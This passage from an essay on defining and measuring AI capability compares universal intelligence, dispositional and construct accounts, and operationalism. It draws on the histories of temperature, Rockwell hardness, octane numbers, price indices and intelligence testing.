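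The argument is strong because a random sample needs a defined population, and NIST's generalized accuracy faces the same difficulty. The MATH benchmark has 12,500 competition problems, but there is no complete list of mathematical problems to draw them from. Competition problems are also unusual in having short answers that somebody already knows. Mathematical reasoning also includes finding the mistake in a colleague's proof and deciding which equations describe a bridge. Nobody can say what share of the test each kind of task should have.

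Benchmark makers often don't try to solve this problem. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Nearly half targeted something with a contested or missing definition, and more than a quarter relied on convenience samples.

The argument may also count against ordinary exams, though. Schools have no list of all the uses of algebra, yet an algebra exam can help predict who will cope with an engineering degree. Salaudeen and colleagues note that changes to training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to improve performance on new tasks. A defender of the position can accept this but reply that somebody had to check those new tasks to find out, and that the check supports a claim only about tasks of that kind, not about "everything". On this view, the engineering firm can have a measurand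 for a bounded list of problems, but not for "mathematical reasoning", which has no such list.

### A formula that covers every task

A mathematical rule can define a population without a list of its members. Legg and Hutter (2007) used this idea in *Universal Intelligence* to define intelligence for any machine. They started with an informal definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of it mathematically.

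In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and receives a reward if it is right. An agent that always guesses one head will win half the time if the coins are fair. A mathematics exam also fits this form, with problems as observations, answers as actions and marks as rewards.

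The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, considered purely as a rule that chooses an action given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
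- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

If one environment needs 20 bits and another needs 50, the simpler one has 2³⁰ times the weight, or about a billion times.

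Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, so a marker who accepts only 10 is rewarding a preference for simplicity.

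The formula favours breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in one complicated environment and fails in simple ones. A program that could only prove deep theorems would score badly for the same reason. The formula does not score mathematical reasoning separately, but such reasoning raises an agent's score wherever it earns reward. Anyone who wanted to measure it alone would face the same boundary problem of deciding which environments count as mathematical.

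Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Finding a 40-bit program for an environment shows that its K is at most 40. Proving that no shorter program would do requires knowing what all the shorter programs eventually produce, but some of them run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of those. Legg and Hutter reply that they have defined a concept, and that tests can approximate it. They suggest generating environments at random and weighting the agent's results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the value but cannot establish how close it is.

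The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A reference machine is in effect a programming language, and a task that is short to describe in one language may be long in another. If two machines can each imitate the other with a 30-bit program, their values of K for any environment differ by at most 30 bits. That difference is small for an environment that takes a million bits to describe, but because K is an exponent in the formula, it can change the environment's weight by a factor of a billion. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that switching machines could change which of two agents scored higher, but expected little effect for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

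Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. In one of their constructions, the agent's first action determines all its reward in an environment. Suppose that answering "7" on the first turn earns the maximum reward forever and any other answer earns none. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divides the rest among all the others, which meets the formal requirements because every environment still has some weight. An agent that always answers "7" then scores above 0.999 out of 1, while a brilliant mathematician who starts with any other answer scores below 0.001.

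They also proved more generally that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible under some reference machine. AIXI, the theoretical agent that is optimal for one machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. They concluded that this kind of intelligence score is entirely subjective. Hutter co-authored both the definition and this result.

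Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one for evaluators to use instead. Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Evaluators could require a short translation to some standard machine, but they would still have to choose the standard.

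A committee could choose a reference machine, as industry chose 20 °C for lengths, but no correction converts an agent's score from one machine to another the way an engineer corrects a length for temperature. Changing the machine may also change the agent's rank completely.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the definition of universal intelligence. The engineering firm might well agree, since it designs the buildings its clients want, and a calculation needn't become half as important with every extra bit needed to describe it. Universal intelligence is therefore formally a measurand, relative to a reference machine, but the definition gives a buyer no reason to care how it weights environments.

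### Capability as a disposition

A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because "fragile" means that it would break if something struck it hard enough. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and Voudouris and colleagues argue that the capabilities of AI systems are dispositions too. On their account, performance on a test shows a system's capability in a few situations, but the capability also includes what the system would do in others.

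They distinguish capabilities from propensities. Capabilities concern how behaviour varies with the demands of a task, while propensities concern how it varies with incentives. A system that could design a dangerous chemical but reliably refuses has the capability and only a weak propensity. In both cases the thing to measure is a relationship. For a capability, it is

p(success | task demands, system),

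the probability of success given how demanding the task is and which system attempts it. Voudouris and colleagues lay out four steps for measuring it, with arithmetic as their illustration:

1. **Specify the system.** The language model alone and the same model with a calculator have different dispositions. A glass in a protective box is still fragile, though the box and glass together may not be.
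2. **Propose what makes the task hard.** For arithmetic, this might be the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying is involved.
3. **Measure those features before testing.** Otherwise "difficult" may just mean "whatever the system got wrong".
4. **Vary the features systematically.** The tester repeats each kind of problem many times and records how the success rate changes.

The result is a curve, or a surface if several features matter. Suppose two models attempt equal numbers of problems with 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps:

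| Steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 90% | 65% |
| 8 | 60% | 65% |
| 16 | 10% | 60% |
| **Average** | **65%** | **65%** |

Model A is dependable on problems of up to four steps and nearly useless at 16, while model B makes mistakes at every length, perhaps because it misreads the question. A benchmark that reported only the average would rate them equal. If a user requires 90% reliability, model A's limit is four steps, and model B doesn't meet the requirement at any length. This limit is also measured in steps, a unit that doesn't depend on which problems the benchmark included.

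Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping eight makeshift indicators in it, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and counting how many react. If five do, the tea's temperature is "62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different set of indicators would give a different number.

They make a similar criticism of item response theory, which CAISI used for its overall estimate. When analysts infer both difficulty and ability from the pattern of successes, an item is difficult only in the sense that many systems failed it, and adding or removing systems can change all the estimates. This objection is a little too strong, because if the simplest version of the theory fits the data well, adding a stronger system should do little more than shift the scale's zero point and make the estimates more precise.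 The objection is stronger when the fit is poor, and they are right that a difficulty estimate alone isn't enough to work out why an item is hard or how to write another like it.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a related account in *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They keep the quotation marks because a model need not have intentions. The condition matters because a model can fail either because it lacks the capability or because it didn't "try". A model that gets an olympiad problem wrong when a prompt demands an immediate answer might solve it if allowed to write out its working. CAISI switched off some safeguards in its tests for a similar reason.

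A conditional claim also has to specify its conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws on Harding and Sharadin for two kinds. Identity conditions establish exactly which system the claim is about, and background conditions are much the same as test conditions. The paper also adopts their description of most prompting strategies as templates, pre-written text into which the tester inserts each question. The claim "This system can do olympiad algebra" is incomplete unless it specifies the template and the number of tokens.

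The weak point of the dispositional account is its second step. Counting steps works for arithmetic, but it is much harder to say in advance what makes a proof difficult. A long proof may be easy for a system that saw a similar one in training, and a two-line proof may depend on an idea that few people would have. Each feature a tester includes adds a dimension to the result, and anyone who wants one number from it has to choose weights again.

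Voudouris and colleagues accept that AI has no mature theory of which features matter, but argue that early thermometer makers also had wrong theories of heat and made progress because they stated their assumptions and could revise them. An explicit guess about what makes algebra hard can be tested and found wrong, whereas researchers can report a benchmark average without committing to any such guess.

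They also hope to extrapolate to tasks that testers can't safely set, or that exceed what people can do and grade. In mathematics, human ability limits testing less than they suggest, because software can check a formal proof that no human has written. Extrapolation is also risky, since Model A's curve from 2 to 16 steps is a poor guide to its performance at 64 steps if the model starts writing a program for longer calculations. Still, for a named system and stated demands, the dispositional account provides a measurand, the one most like the length of a bar at a stated temperature.

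### Capability as a construct

Social scientists have long measured things that people disagree about, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI evaluators face the same kind of task. They take a four-level framework from Adcock and Collier, two political scientists. Applied to mathematical reasoning, it might look like this:

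| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Calculating, proving, estimating, spotting errors, choosing a model |
| Systematized concept | One explicit formulation | Writing a valid proof of an unfamiliar statement using school mathematics |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure for obtaining results | 20 olympiad problems, a marking scheme and trained markers |
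| Instance-level measurements | The individual results | A mark for each of the 20 answers |

Three processes connect the levels. Systematization makes the background concept explicit, operationalization turns the explicit concept into an instrument, and application uses the instrument to produce measurements. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to skip systematization. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both relied on broad definitions and on crowdworkers, who had to fall back on their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of a stereotype.

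Systematization separates disagreements about a concept from disagreements about how to measure it. An engineer may object that defining mathematical reasoning as proof-writing is wrong for a firm that mostly checks calculations. A statistician may accept that definition but object that 20 problems are too few to measure the concept. The engineer can debate the concept without knowing how the test works, and better data would not settle that debate. In metrological terms, the systematized concept serves as the definition of the measurand.

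Salaudeen and colleagues begin from the claim somebody wants to make. If the system solved 15 of 20 olympiad problems, it is fairly reasonable to claim that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. Claiming that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires much more evidence. Textbook accuracy is what they call a criterion, which a tester can observe directly, while mathematical reasoning is a construct, which has to be inferred. They sort the questions an evaluator should ask into five kinds of validity:

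- **Content validity:** Do olympiad problems cover the material the claim is about?
- **Criterion validity:** Do the scores agree with an established standard, or predict later results?
- **Construct validity:** Do the scores reflect the whole construct and nothing else? A system that loses marks for badly formatted answers is failing at something other than reasoning.
- **External validity:** Would the result hold in another setting, or with problems in another format?
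- **Consequential validity:** What happens when people use the score? Developers who concentrate on olympiad problems may neglect other kinds of reasoning.

Valid answers to all five would still not show that the construct is a quantity. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) uses the representational theory of measurement to explain what more is needed. In this theory, numbers measure a property when the relations among the numbers match the relations among the things measured. If larger numbers are to mean greater capability, "at least as capable as" must be transitive, so that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. A single ranking also requires that every pair of systems be comparable.

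Neither condition is guaranteed. Suppose three models rank as follows in three areas of mathematics:

| Area | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | A | B | C |
| Geometry | C | A | B |
| Probability | B | C | A |

Suppose model A beats model B in most areas, B beats C in most areas, and C beats A in most areas. If the more capable model is the one that wins in most areas, no assignment of numbers can represent these results. If a more capable model must win in every area, no two of these models are comparable. Averaging their scores would produce a ranking, but it would add weights that the original comparison didn't contain. Perrier accepts that capability might not have a single linear scale and that evaluators may need partial or multidimensional orderings.

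Perrier suggests that every measurement claim should state which systems it covers, the numerical scale it uses, the rule that assigns numbers to those systems, and the ways the numbers could be rescaled without changing their meaning. For example, if a leaderboard supports only a ranking, replacing its scores of 10, 20 and 30 with 1, 2 and 900 would not change what they mean. The proposal is so far an outline of a theory and does not work out a scale for any capability.

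Two teams can systematize mathematical reasoning differently, follow the framework faithfully and still produce different rankings. Wallach and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. They value measurement theory because it lets people say precisely what an instrument measures, and they expect it often to expose an evaluation's shortcomings. They emphasize stating the concept before building an instrument, while Salaudeen and colleagues think a tailored test for every claim is impractical and emphasize working out which claims existing results can support. Both approaches allow a measurand, but only for one chosen formulation of the concept, and evidence that the formulation is good has to come from outside the definition.

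### Capability as the score itself

Operationalists avoid asking what lies behind the score. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in the 1920s that a concept is synonymous with the operations used to measure it. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests", which Legg and Hutter consider less facetious than it sounds. On this view, mathematical reasoning for the engineering firm would be the score on an agreed set of olympiad problems, with an agreed prompt, budget and marking scheme.

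Defining a capability by the procedure that measures it has practical advantages. The definitional uncertainty can be very small because the procedure specifies every detail. Laboratories can compare their results without waiting for a theory of reasoning. Metrologists already accept method-defined quantities such as hardness.

Legg and Hutter's objection to operationalism comes from the definition of randomness. Suppose statisticians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests. Somebody could then construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random by definition. Similarly, a table of the correct answers to 20 olympiad problems scores 100% on them, so an operationalist would have to credit it with perfect mathematical reasoning. Most people would say that the test had failed, but that judgment requires an idea of mathematical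 reasoning that is independent of the test.

A careful operationalist can rename the quantity "olympiad score", keep the problems secret and replace the test when it stops being useful. Perrier, who leans towards realism about capabilities, also sees an advantage in focusing on repeatable procedures rather than nebulous concepts. But the firm wanted to know about its structural calculations, and under the more accurate name, the score no longer even appears to provide that information. To judge whether the score is useful, the operationalist has to compare it with something else, such as errors caught in real projects, which brings back the validity questions. Replacing the test also replaces the quantity, so a strict operationalist can't ask whether the new version measures the old ability better.

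### The quantity defined and the quantity wanted

All five positions leave a gap between what a test measures and what its user wants to know. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, analyses this gap in medical software as target specification bias, the mismatch between how decision-makers define a variable and how the software's designers operationalize it.

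In Tal's main example, researchers in the 1990s trained software to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. One neural network was fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, meaning that 86% of the time it would give a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Another program trained on the same records learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The records correctly showed that asthmatic patients died less often, but this was because doctors treated them more aggressively and often sent them straight to intensive care. Software that followed the records could have sent asthmatics home, because it didn't predict what doctors needed to know, which was who would be in danger if everyone received the same care.

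Better data would not have solved this, because no hospital had records from a world of equal treatment. Tal argues that metrologists routinely deal with such gaps. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside influence, which no laboratory has. Scientists who run the best atomic clocks therefore model how each clock departs from this ideal. For example, they vary the density of the caesium atoms and predict the frequency at zero density. They then correct for the difference and include the remaining doubt in the clock's uncertainty.

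Tal's article is about prediction in healthcare, but the distinction also helps to compare the positions on capability. The firm's target is roughly how often the system would catch errors in its own future calculations, with its own engineers reviewing the output. Each position offers a different measurand:

| Position | What a tester can measure | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| No general benchmark | Accuracy on a bounded set of problems | That set |
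| Universal intelligence | Weighted reward over all computable environments, approximately | A reference machine |
| Disposition | How the chance of success changes with task demands | The system, conditions and chosen demands |
| Construct | The systematized concept | One formulation and the evidence for its validity |
| Operationalism | The score | The test procedure |

Defining a quantity by an ideal that nobody can reach is not a fatal flaw, since the SI second is defined that way too. But clock-makers can estimate how far their clocks are from the ideal, while testers have no way to bound how far their scores are from the exact value of universal intelligence. Even that exact value would not be the firm's target. Operationalism removes the gap between the score and the definition, but the gap between the score and the firm's target stays as wide as before.

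The dispositional account is closest to the clock-makers' method, because testers vary conditions to predict what would happen in others. It works only to the extent that testers have identified the demands that matter. The construct approach helps less with prediction, but in the pneumonia case it would have prompted someone to ask whether recorded deaths were the right way to define risk. An evaluator could use both by first defining what "checking structural calculations" covers and then varying the length and type of calculation.

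According to Tal, an operationalization can succeed without being identical to its target. A kitchen scale can weigh flour without comparing it with the physical constants that define the kilogram, because the links between the scale and those constants are stable and well enough known. The firm could start to establish such a link by giving several systems old calculations whose errors its engineers have found. If systems with higher olympiad scores consistently caught more of those errors, the score would be useful to the firm even though it measures something else. The firm would have to repeat the check when the systems, the test or the kind of building changed.

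## Quantities that were measured before they were well defined

The engineering firm could learn from experience how useful olympiad scores are to it, without defining mathematical reasoning. Scientists and engineers measured temperature, the hardness of metals and the knock resistance of petrol in much the same way. Economists and psychologists have also produced influential numbers while still disagreeing about what those numbers represent.

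### Temperature

In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard. Thermometer makers needed fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, they tried the melting point of butter, the heat of blood and the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars before most settled on the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water.

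Boiling water was a poor fixed point for thermometers. Its temperature varies with air pressure, so a Royal Society committee formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112 °C before it boiled. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.0 °C in a metal one. The temperature of the steam above the water was much steadier, and thermometer makers adopted it as the fixed point long before anyone could explain why it varied less.

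The fixed points settled only the two ends of the scale. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 and disagreed in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A liquid thermometer is accurate if its liquid expands evenly with temperature, but checking this requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. An observer uses a law X = f(Y) to infer an unobservable quantity X from an observable quantity Y, but can't test the law without independent values of X.

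De Luc tried to obtain those values by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. For a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he favoured mercury. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which John Dalton and others disputed.

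In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using almost no theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, and Regnault chose air for high temperatures. He was somewhat lucky, because several types of thermometer might each have passed the test and still disagreed with one another.

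William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied a definition that didn't depend on any substance. In his version of 1854, an ideal heat engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, and

T₁ ÷ T₂ = Q₁ ÷ Q₂.

An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would give out about 73 units of heat for every 100 it took in, so the two temperatures are in the ratio 100 to 73. Nobody can build such an engine, so James Joule and Thomson instead measured how much real gases cool when they pass through a narrow opening, and calculated the air thermometer's error from that. According to NYU, their corrections were 0.04 degrees at 40 °C and 0.41 degrees at 300 °C. Later physicists estimated the corrections from air-thermometer readings, recalibrated the thermometer and repeated the process. This works as long as the corrections keep shrinking, although it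 looks circular. Chang calls it "epistemic iteration", in which each stage relies on the previous standard and then improves it.

AI benchmarks can differ as the liquid thermometers did, with two tests both running from 0 to 100% but spacing the same models quite differently in between. Regnault's test can also be adapted to benchmarks without a theory of capability. Two teams could write separate benchmarks from one specification and check whether models get the same scores on both. Thermometry had an easier start, because mercury and alcohol thermometers at least ranked baths in the same order from colder to hotter, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on some of CAISI's benchmarks and lost to it on others.

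### Rockwell hardness

Stanley Rockwell invented his hardness test in 1919 while working at a ball-bearing factory. In the version for hard steel, the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, increases the force, and then returns to the small one. The result depends on h, the difference in depth between the two readings at the small force:

hardness = 100 − h ÷ 0.002 mm.

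If the indentation depth h is 0.08 mm, the hardness is 60. Low (2001) explains in the NIST guide *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials* that Rockwell hardness can be measured only with the Rockwell test, because the number depends on how the test is defined. Hardness is therefore a method-defined quantity, but it is still useful because it correlates with properties such as tensile strength and wear resistance.

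People measured Rockwell hardness for decades before it had a precise definition. The *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition* from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures now fixes twelve parameters, including a cone angle of 120°, a tip radius of 200 micrometres, a total force of about 1,471 newtons held for five seconds, and a temperature of 23 °C.

National institutes certify steel blocks so that factories can check their hardness-testing machines. When NIST began selling these blocks in 1998, its scale agreed well with scales abroad but differed from the one American industry had been using, especially for the hardest steels. Song, Low and colleagues had judged in *Establishing a Worldwide Unified Rockwell Hardness Scale With Metrology Traceability* (1997) that a common scale was feasible to within about 0.2 points. An international comparison in 1999 nevertheless found significant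 differences between countries, which Low attributes mainly to differences in test cycles and diamond indenters.

Defining hardness tests meant balancing precision against continuity with industrial practice. Longer holding times gave steadier readings, but some of the settings that gave the steadiest readings lay outside the limits that industry used. Low, Germak and colleagues (2021) report in *Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* that the international working group stayed within those limits and chose the most stable settings there. They expect the definitions to change as the methods improve.

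A laboratory can check its hardness-testing machine by calibrating the force, the depth gauge and the other parts separately, or by testing a certified block and comparing the result. *Certification Report for SRM 2810a, 2811a, and 2812a* (Ahure Powell, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST calibrates the parts of its own machine before certifying blocks for everyone else. Neither check is enough for every user. *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements* (Low, Germak and Herrmann, 2010) warns that two faults in a machine can cancel out on a block, and that good results on one material don't guarantee good results on another.

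A benchmark score with a fixed prompt, budget and grader is method-defined in the same sense. AI testers already do something like the check on separate parts when they record these settings, but they have no equivalent of the certified block. Publishing the test procedure also doesn't change a steel bar, whereas a developer can train a model on material that resembles the test, which may weaken the correlations that made the score useful.

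### Octane number

Knock is a form of abnormal combustion that can damage a petrol engine. In the 1920s, laboratories rated fuels for knock in many incompatible ways. Petrol made a poor standard because its composition is complex and varies from batch to batch. Graham Edgar, a chemist at the Ethyl Corporation, proposed using two pure substances as the standard: heptane, which knocks badly, and iso-octane, which resists knock. A fuel's octane number is the percentage of iso-octane in the mixture of the two that knocks as much as the fuel does in a specified engine. If a fuel matches a mixture of 90% iso-octane and 10% heptane, its octane number is 90. ASTM, the standards organisation, still defines the scale by the composition of these mixtures.

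The first procedure, now called the research method, gave repeatable results but predicted performance on the road poorly. *Antiknock Research Coordinates Laboratory and Road Tests* (Veal, Best and colleagues, 1933) describes how a committee of the oil and car industries set out to fix this. Marshall's *Early Liquid Fuels and the Controversial Octane Number Tests* gives the details. In August 1932, the committee's testers drove 17 cars up a long hill near Uniontown, Pennsylvania, on 15 fuels. The road ratings averaged four points below the laboratory ratings, and some were ten points below. The committee then tried 68 variations of the laboratory test on the same fuels and chose one that matched the road ratings better, which became the motor method. It runs the engine at 900 revolutions per minute instead of 600 and heats the mixture of fuel and air to about 150 °C.

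The committee had tuned the motor method to those 15 fuels, so a 1934 test with other fuels and 24 cars was a better check. The method's ratings differed from the road ratings by an average of only 0.36 points, although errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. The largest error, 2.7 points, was for a fuel containing benzole, a coal-tar product rich in aromatic compounds.

The two methods give the same fuel different numbers because fuels respond differently to heat and engine speed. Heptane and iso-octane are both paraffins, whose knock resistance changes relatively little in a hotter engine. Aromatic fuels lose more knock resistance, so under the motor method they match a mixture with less iso-octane. For this reason, British engineers had objected to using two paraffins.

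The difference can reverse a ranking. Coordinating Research Council's *Effects of Knock Intensity Measurement Technique and Fuel Chemical Composition* (2021) gives both numbers for several test fuels, and a formula for combining them:

octane index = R − K × (R − M),

where R is the research number, M is the motor number and K depends on the engine and how it is running. Pump ratings in the United States use K = 0.5, which suits engines of the 1950s. In engines studied by 2009, K ranged from −0.6 to 0.2. For two of the fuels, the formula gives:

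| Fuel | Research number | Motor number | Index at K = 0.5 | Index at K = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, mostly paraffins | 95.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 97.8 |
| G, one-third aromatics | 96.5 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 102.9 |

Fuel B is better in the older engine and fuel G in the modern one. Both laboratory numbers are correct, but a driver needs to know which engine the fuel is for. AI testers face the same choice when they set limits on computing or attempts, because one model may gain more than another from higher limits. They have seldom done what the committee did at Uniontown, where it measured performance in use and then changed the laboratory test to match.

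### Consumer price indices

A consumer price index combines thousands of price changes into one number. In its simplest form, a statistician multiplies each item's price change by its share of household spending and adds the results. Suppose that over some period food prices rise by 10%, rents rise by 5% and electronics prices fall by 20%. For a household that spends 50% of its money on food, 40% on rent and 10% on electronics, prices have risen by

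0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 5%.

For a household that spends 20%, 40% and 40%, prices have fallen by 4%. Governments therefore choose weights to suit a purpose. The United States adjusts Social Security pensions by an index based on the spending of urban wage earners and clerical workers, while its headline index covers all urban consumers.

Statistical offices first agreed on the purpose of a price index and the population it covers, and improved the formulas and baskets later. When they replace a basket, they price the old and new ones for the same period and join the two series at that period. If the old index is at 120 when the new one starts at 100, a later reading of 105 on the new index becomes 126 on the old scale.

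CAISI's overall score is built like a price index, except that it gives five domains equal weight instead of basing the weights on a spending survey. An evaluator could do the equivalent of that survey by asking a government department how its staff divide their time among tasks, then weight the benchmarks to match. The result would clearly be an index for that department rather than a universal quantity. Gains on different benchmarks would still be hard to combine. A 10% price rise means the same for bread as for rent, but a gain of ten percentage points may be trivial on one benchmark and a major advance on another.

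### Human intelligence

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a general factor, g, which every test draws on to some extent, plus an ability specific to each test. His theory predicts that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their correlations with g, called their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

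This makes the theory testable. For any four tests, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4. Real data often come close to this pattern, but it doesn't establish that g is a single thing in the mind. Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can also arise if each test draws on a random selection of many small, independent abilities. Likewise, the general factor that researchers have found in AI benchmark scores doesn't establish that AI systems have a single general ability.

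Joel Michell, a psychologist who studies the history of measurement, raises the more basic objection that psychologists assumed intelligence was quantitative and went straight to building tests. A property is quantitative only if its levels have an additive structure, as lengths do when two rods laid end to end equal a third. Whether intelligence has such a structure is an empirical question. S. S. Stevens defined measurement as the assignment of numerals by a rule, and because almost any scoring procedure meets that definition, it helped psychologists overlook the question.

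The theory of conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, offers a way to check. Suppose three pupils have these success rates on three kinds of problem:

| Pupil | Geometry | Fractions | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Anna | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Cara | 65% | 80% | 85% |

Cara is always best and Ben always worst, and geometry is always hardest. Suppose that success depends only on a pupil's ability minus a problem's difficulty. Anna does better at geometry than Ben does at fractions, so her lead over Ben in ability must be larger than the gap in difficulty between geometry and fractions. Ben does better at addition than Cara does at geometry, so the gap in difficulty between geometry and addition must be larger than Cara's lead over Ben. Adding the two inequalities implies that Anna should do better at addition than Cara does at fractions, but Anna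 scores 75% and Cara 80%. No choice of numbers for ability and difficulty can therefore fit this table, even though it ranks the pupils consistently.

Testers could apply the same check to AI models, with enough attempts to rule out chance. The check matters because item response theory, which CAISI used, assumes that success depends on ability minus difficulty. Many psychologists answer Michell by pointing out that intelligence scores predict school and job performance whether or not the trait is quantitative. That is a good reason to use the scores to rank or predict, but it doesn't support claims that one gap in ability is twice as large as another. Early users of thermometers also assumed that temperature was quantitative before they could test it. Later experiments and theory, including Thomson's, supported their assumption, but no comparable work has done so for intelligence.

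### Reference objects for AI

AI evaluation has some of what made these measurements work. It is furthest along on agreed procedures, since the international network of AI institutes has already published best practices. Independent methods have had less chance to converge. Agreement between two benchmarks is weak evidence if both consist of short questions with known answers. Comparing benchmark scores with results in actual use, as in the road tests, would give stronger evidence. Nobody has a theory of capability that does for benchmarks what Thomson's theory did for thermometers. Hardness and octane number show that industry can manage without such a theory, provided everyone can obtain the same reference objects.

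Frozen open-weight models could perhaps serve as reference objects for measuring AI. This is an inference from the histories of hardness and octane, not an institute's proposal. A company can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model. Two laboratories can confirm that they have the same model by comparing digital fingerprints of their files.

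An institute might certify that a frozen model scores 62%, plus or minus one point, on a benchmark under stated conditions. A laboratory that got 55% would know that something was wrong with its set-up before it tested anything new. Evaluators could also use a shared reference model to find out how much differences in set-up explain CAISI's unusually low results on SWE-Bench Verified. The certificate would have to specify the software and numerical precision used to run the model, since identical weights can produce different answers on different systems.

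Reference models could also connect one basket of benchmarks to the next, as statisticians join price indices. An institute would run the same ten frozen models on both baskets and work out a conversion. If the models ranked differently on the new basket, no conversion could be right for all of them, and the institute would know that the two baskets measure different things.

The octane scale also suggests problems with this approach. Heptane and iso-octane blend in any proportion, so every ordinary fuel has an exact match, but a set of frozen models would have gaps. Reference models that were all strong in the same areas could mislead testers about a model with different strengths, much as the two paraffins did for aromatic fuels. The leading closed models would also be above the top of the scale, because the best open-weight models are some months behind them. When fuels became better than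 iso-octane, engineers extended their scale by adding measured amounts of tetraethyl lead to iso-octane. AI institutes would have to keep certifying newer open-weight models and linking them to the old ones.

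## Statistical studies that turn many test scores into one index

Statisticians study how many quantities a collection of benchmarks measures by gathering the scores of many models on many tests and looking for patterns. Frozen reference models can't answer this question, though they could show whether two laboratories run a benchmark in the same way. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, one number per model can summarise most of the results. Researchers have found roughly this pattern in language models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index based on it. The index ranks models fairly well, but it is much less clear whether the distances between its scores mean anything.

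### How many dimensions the scores have

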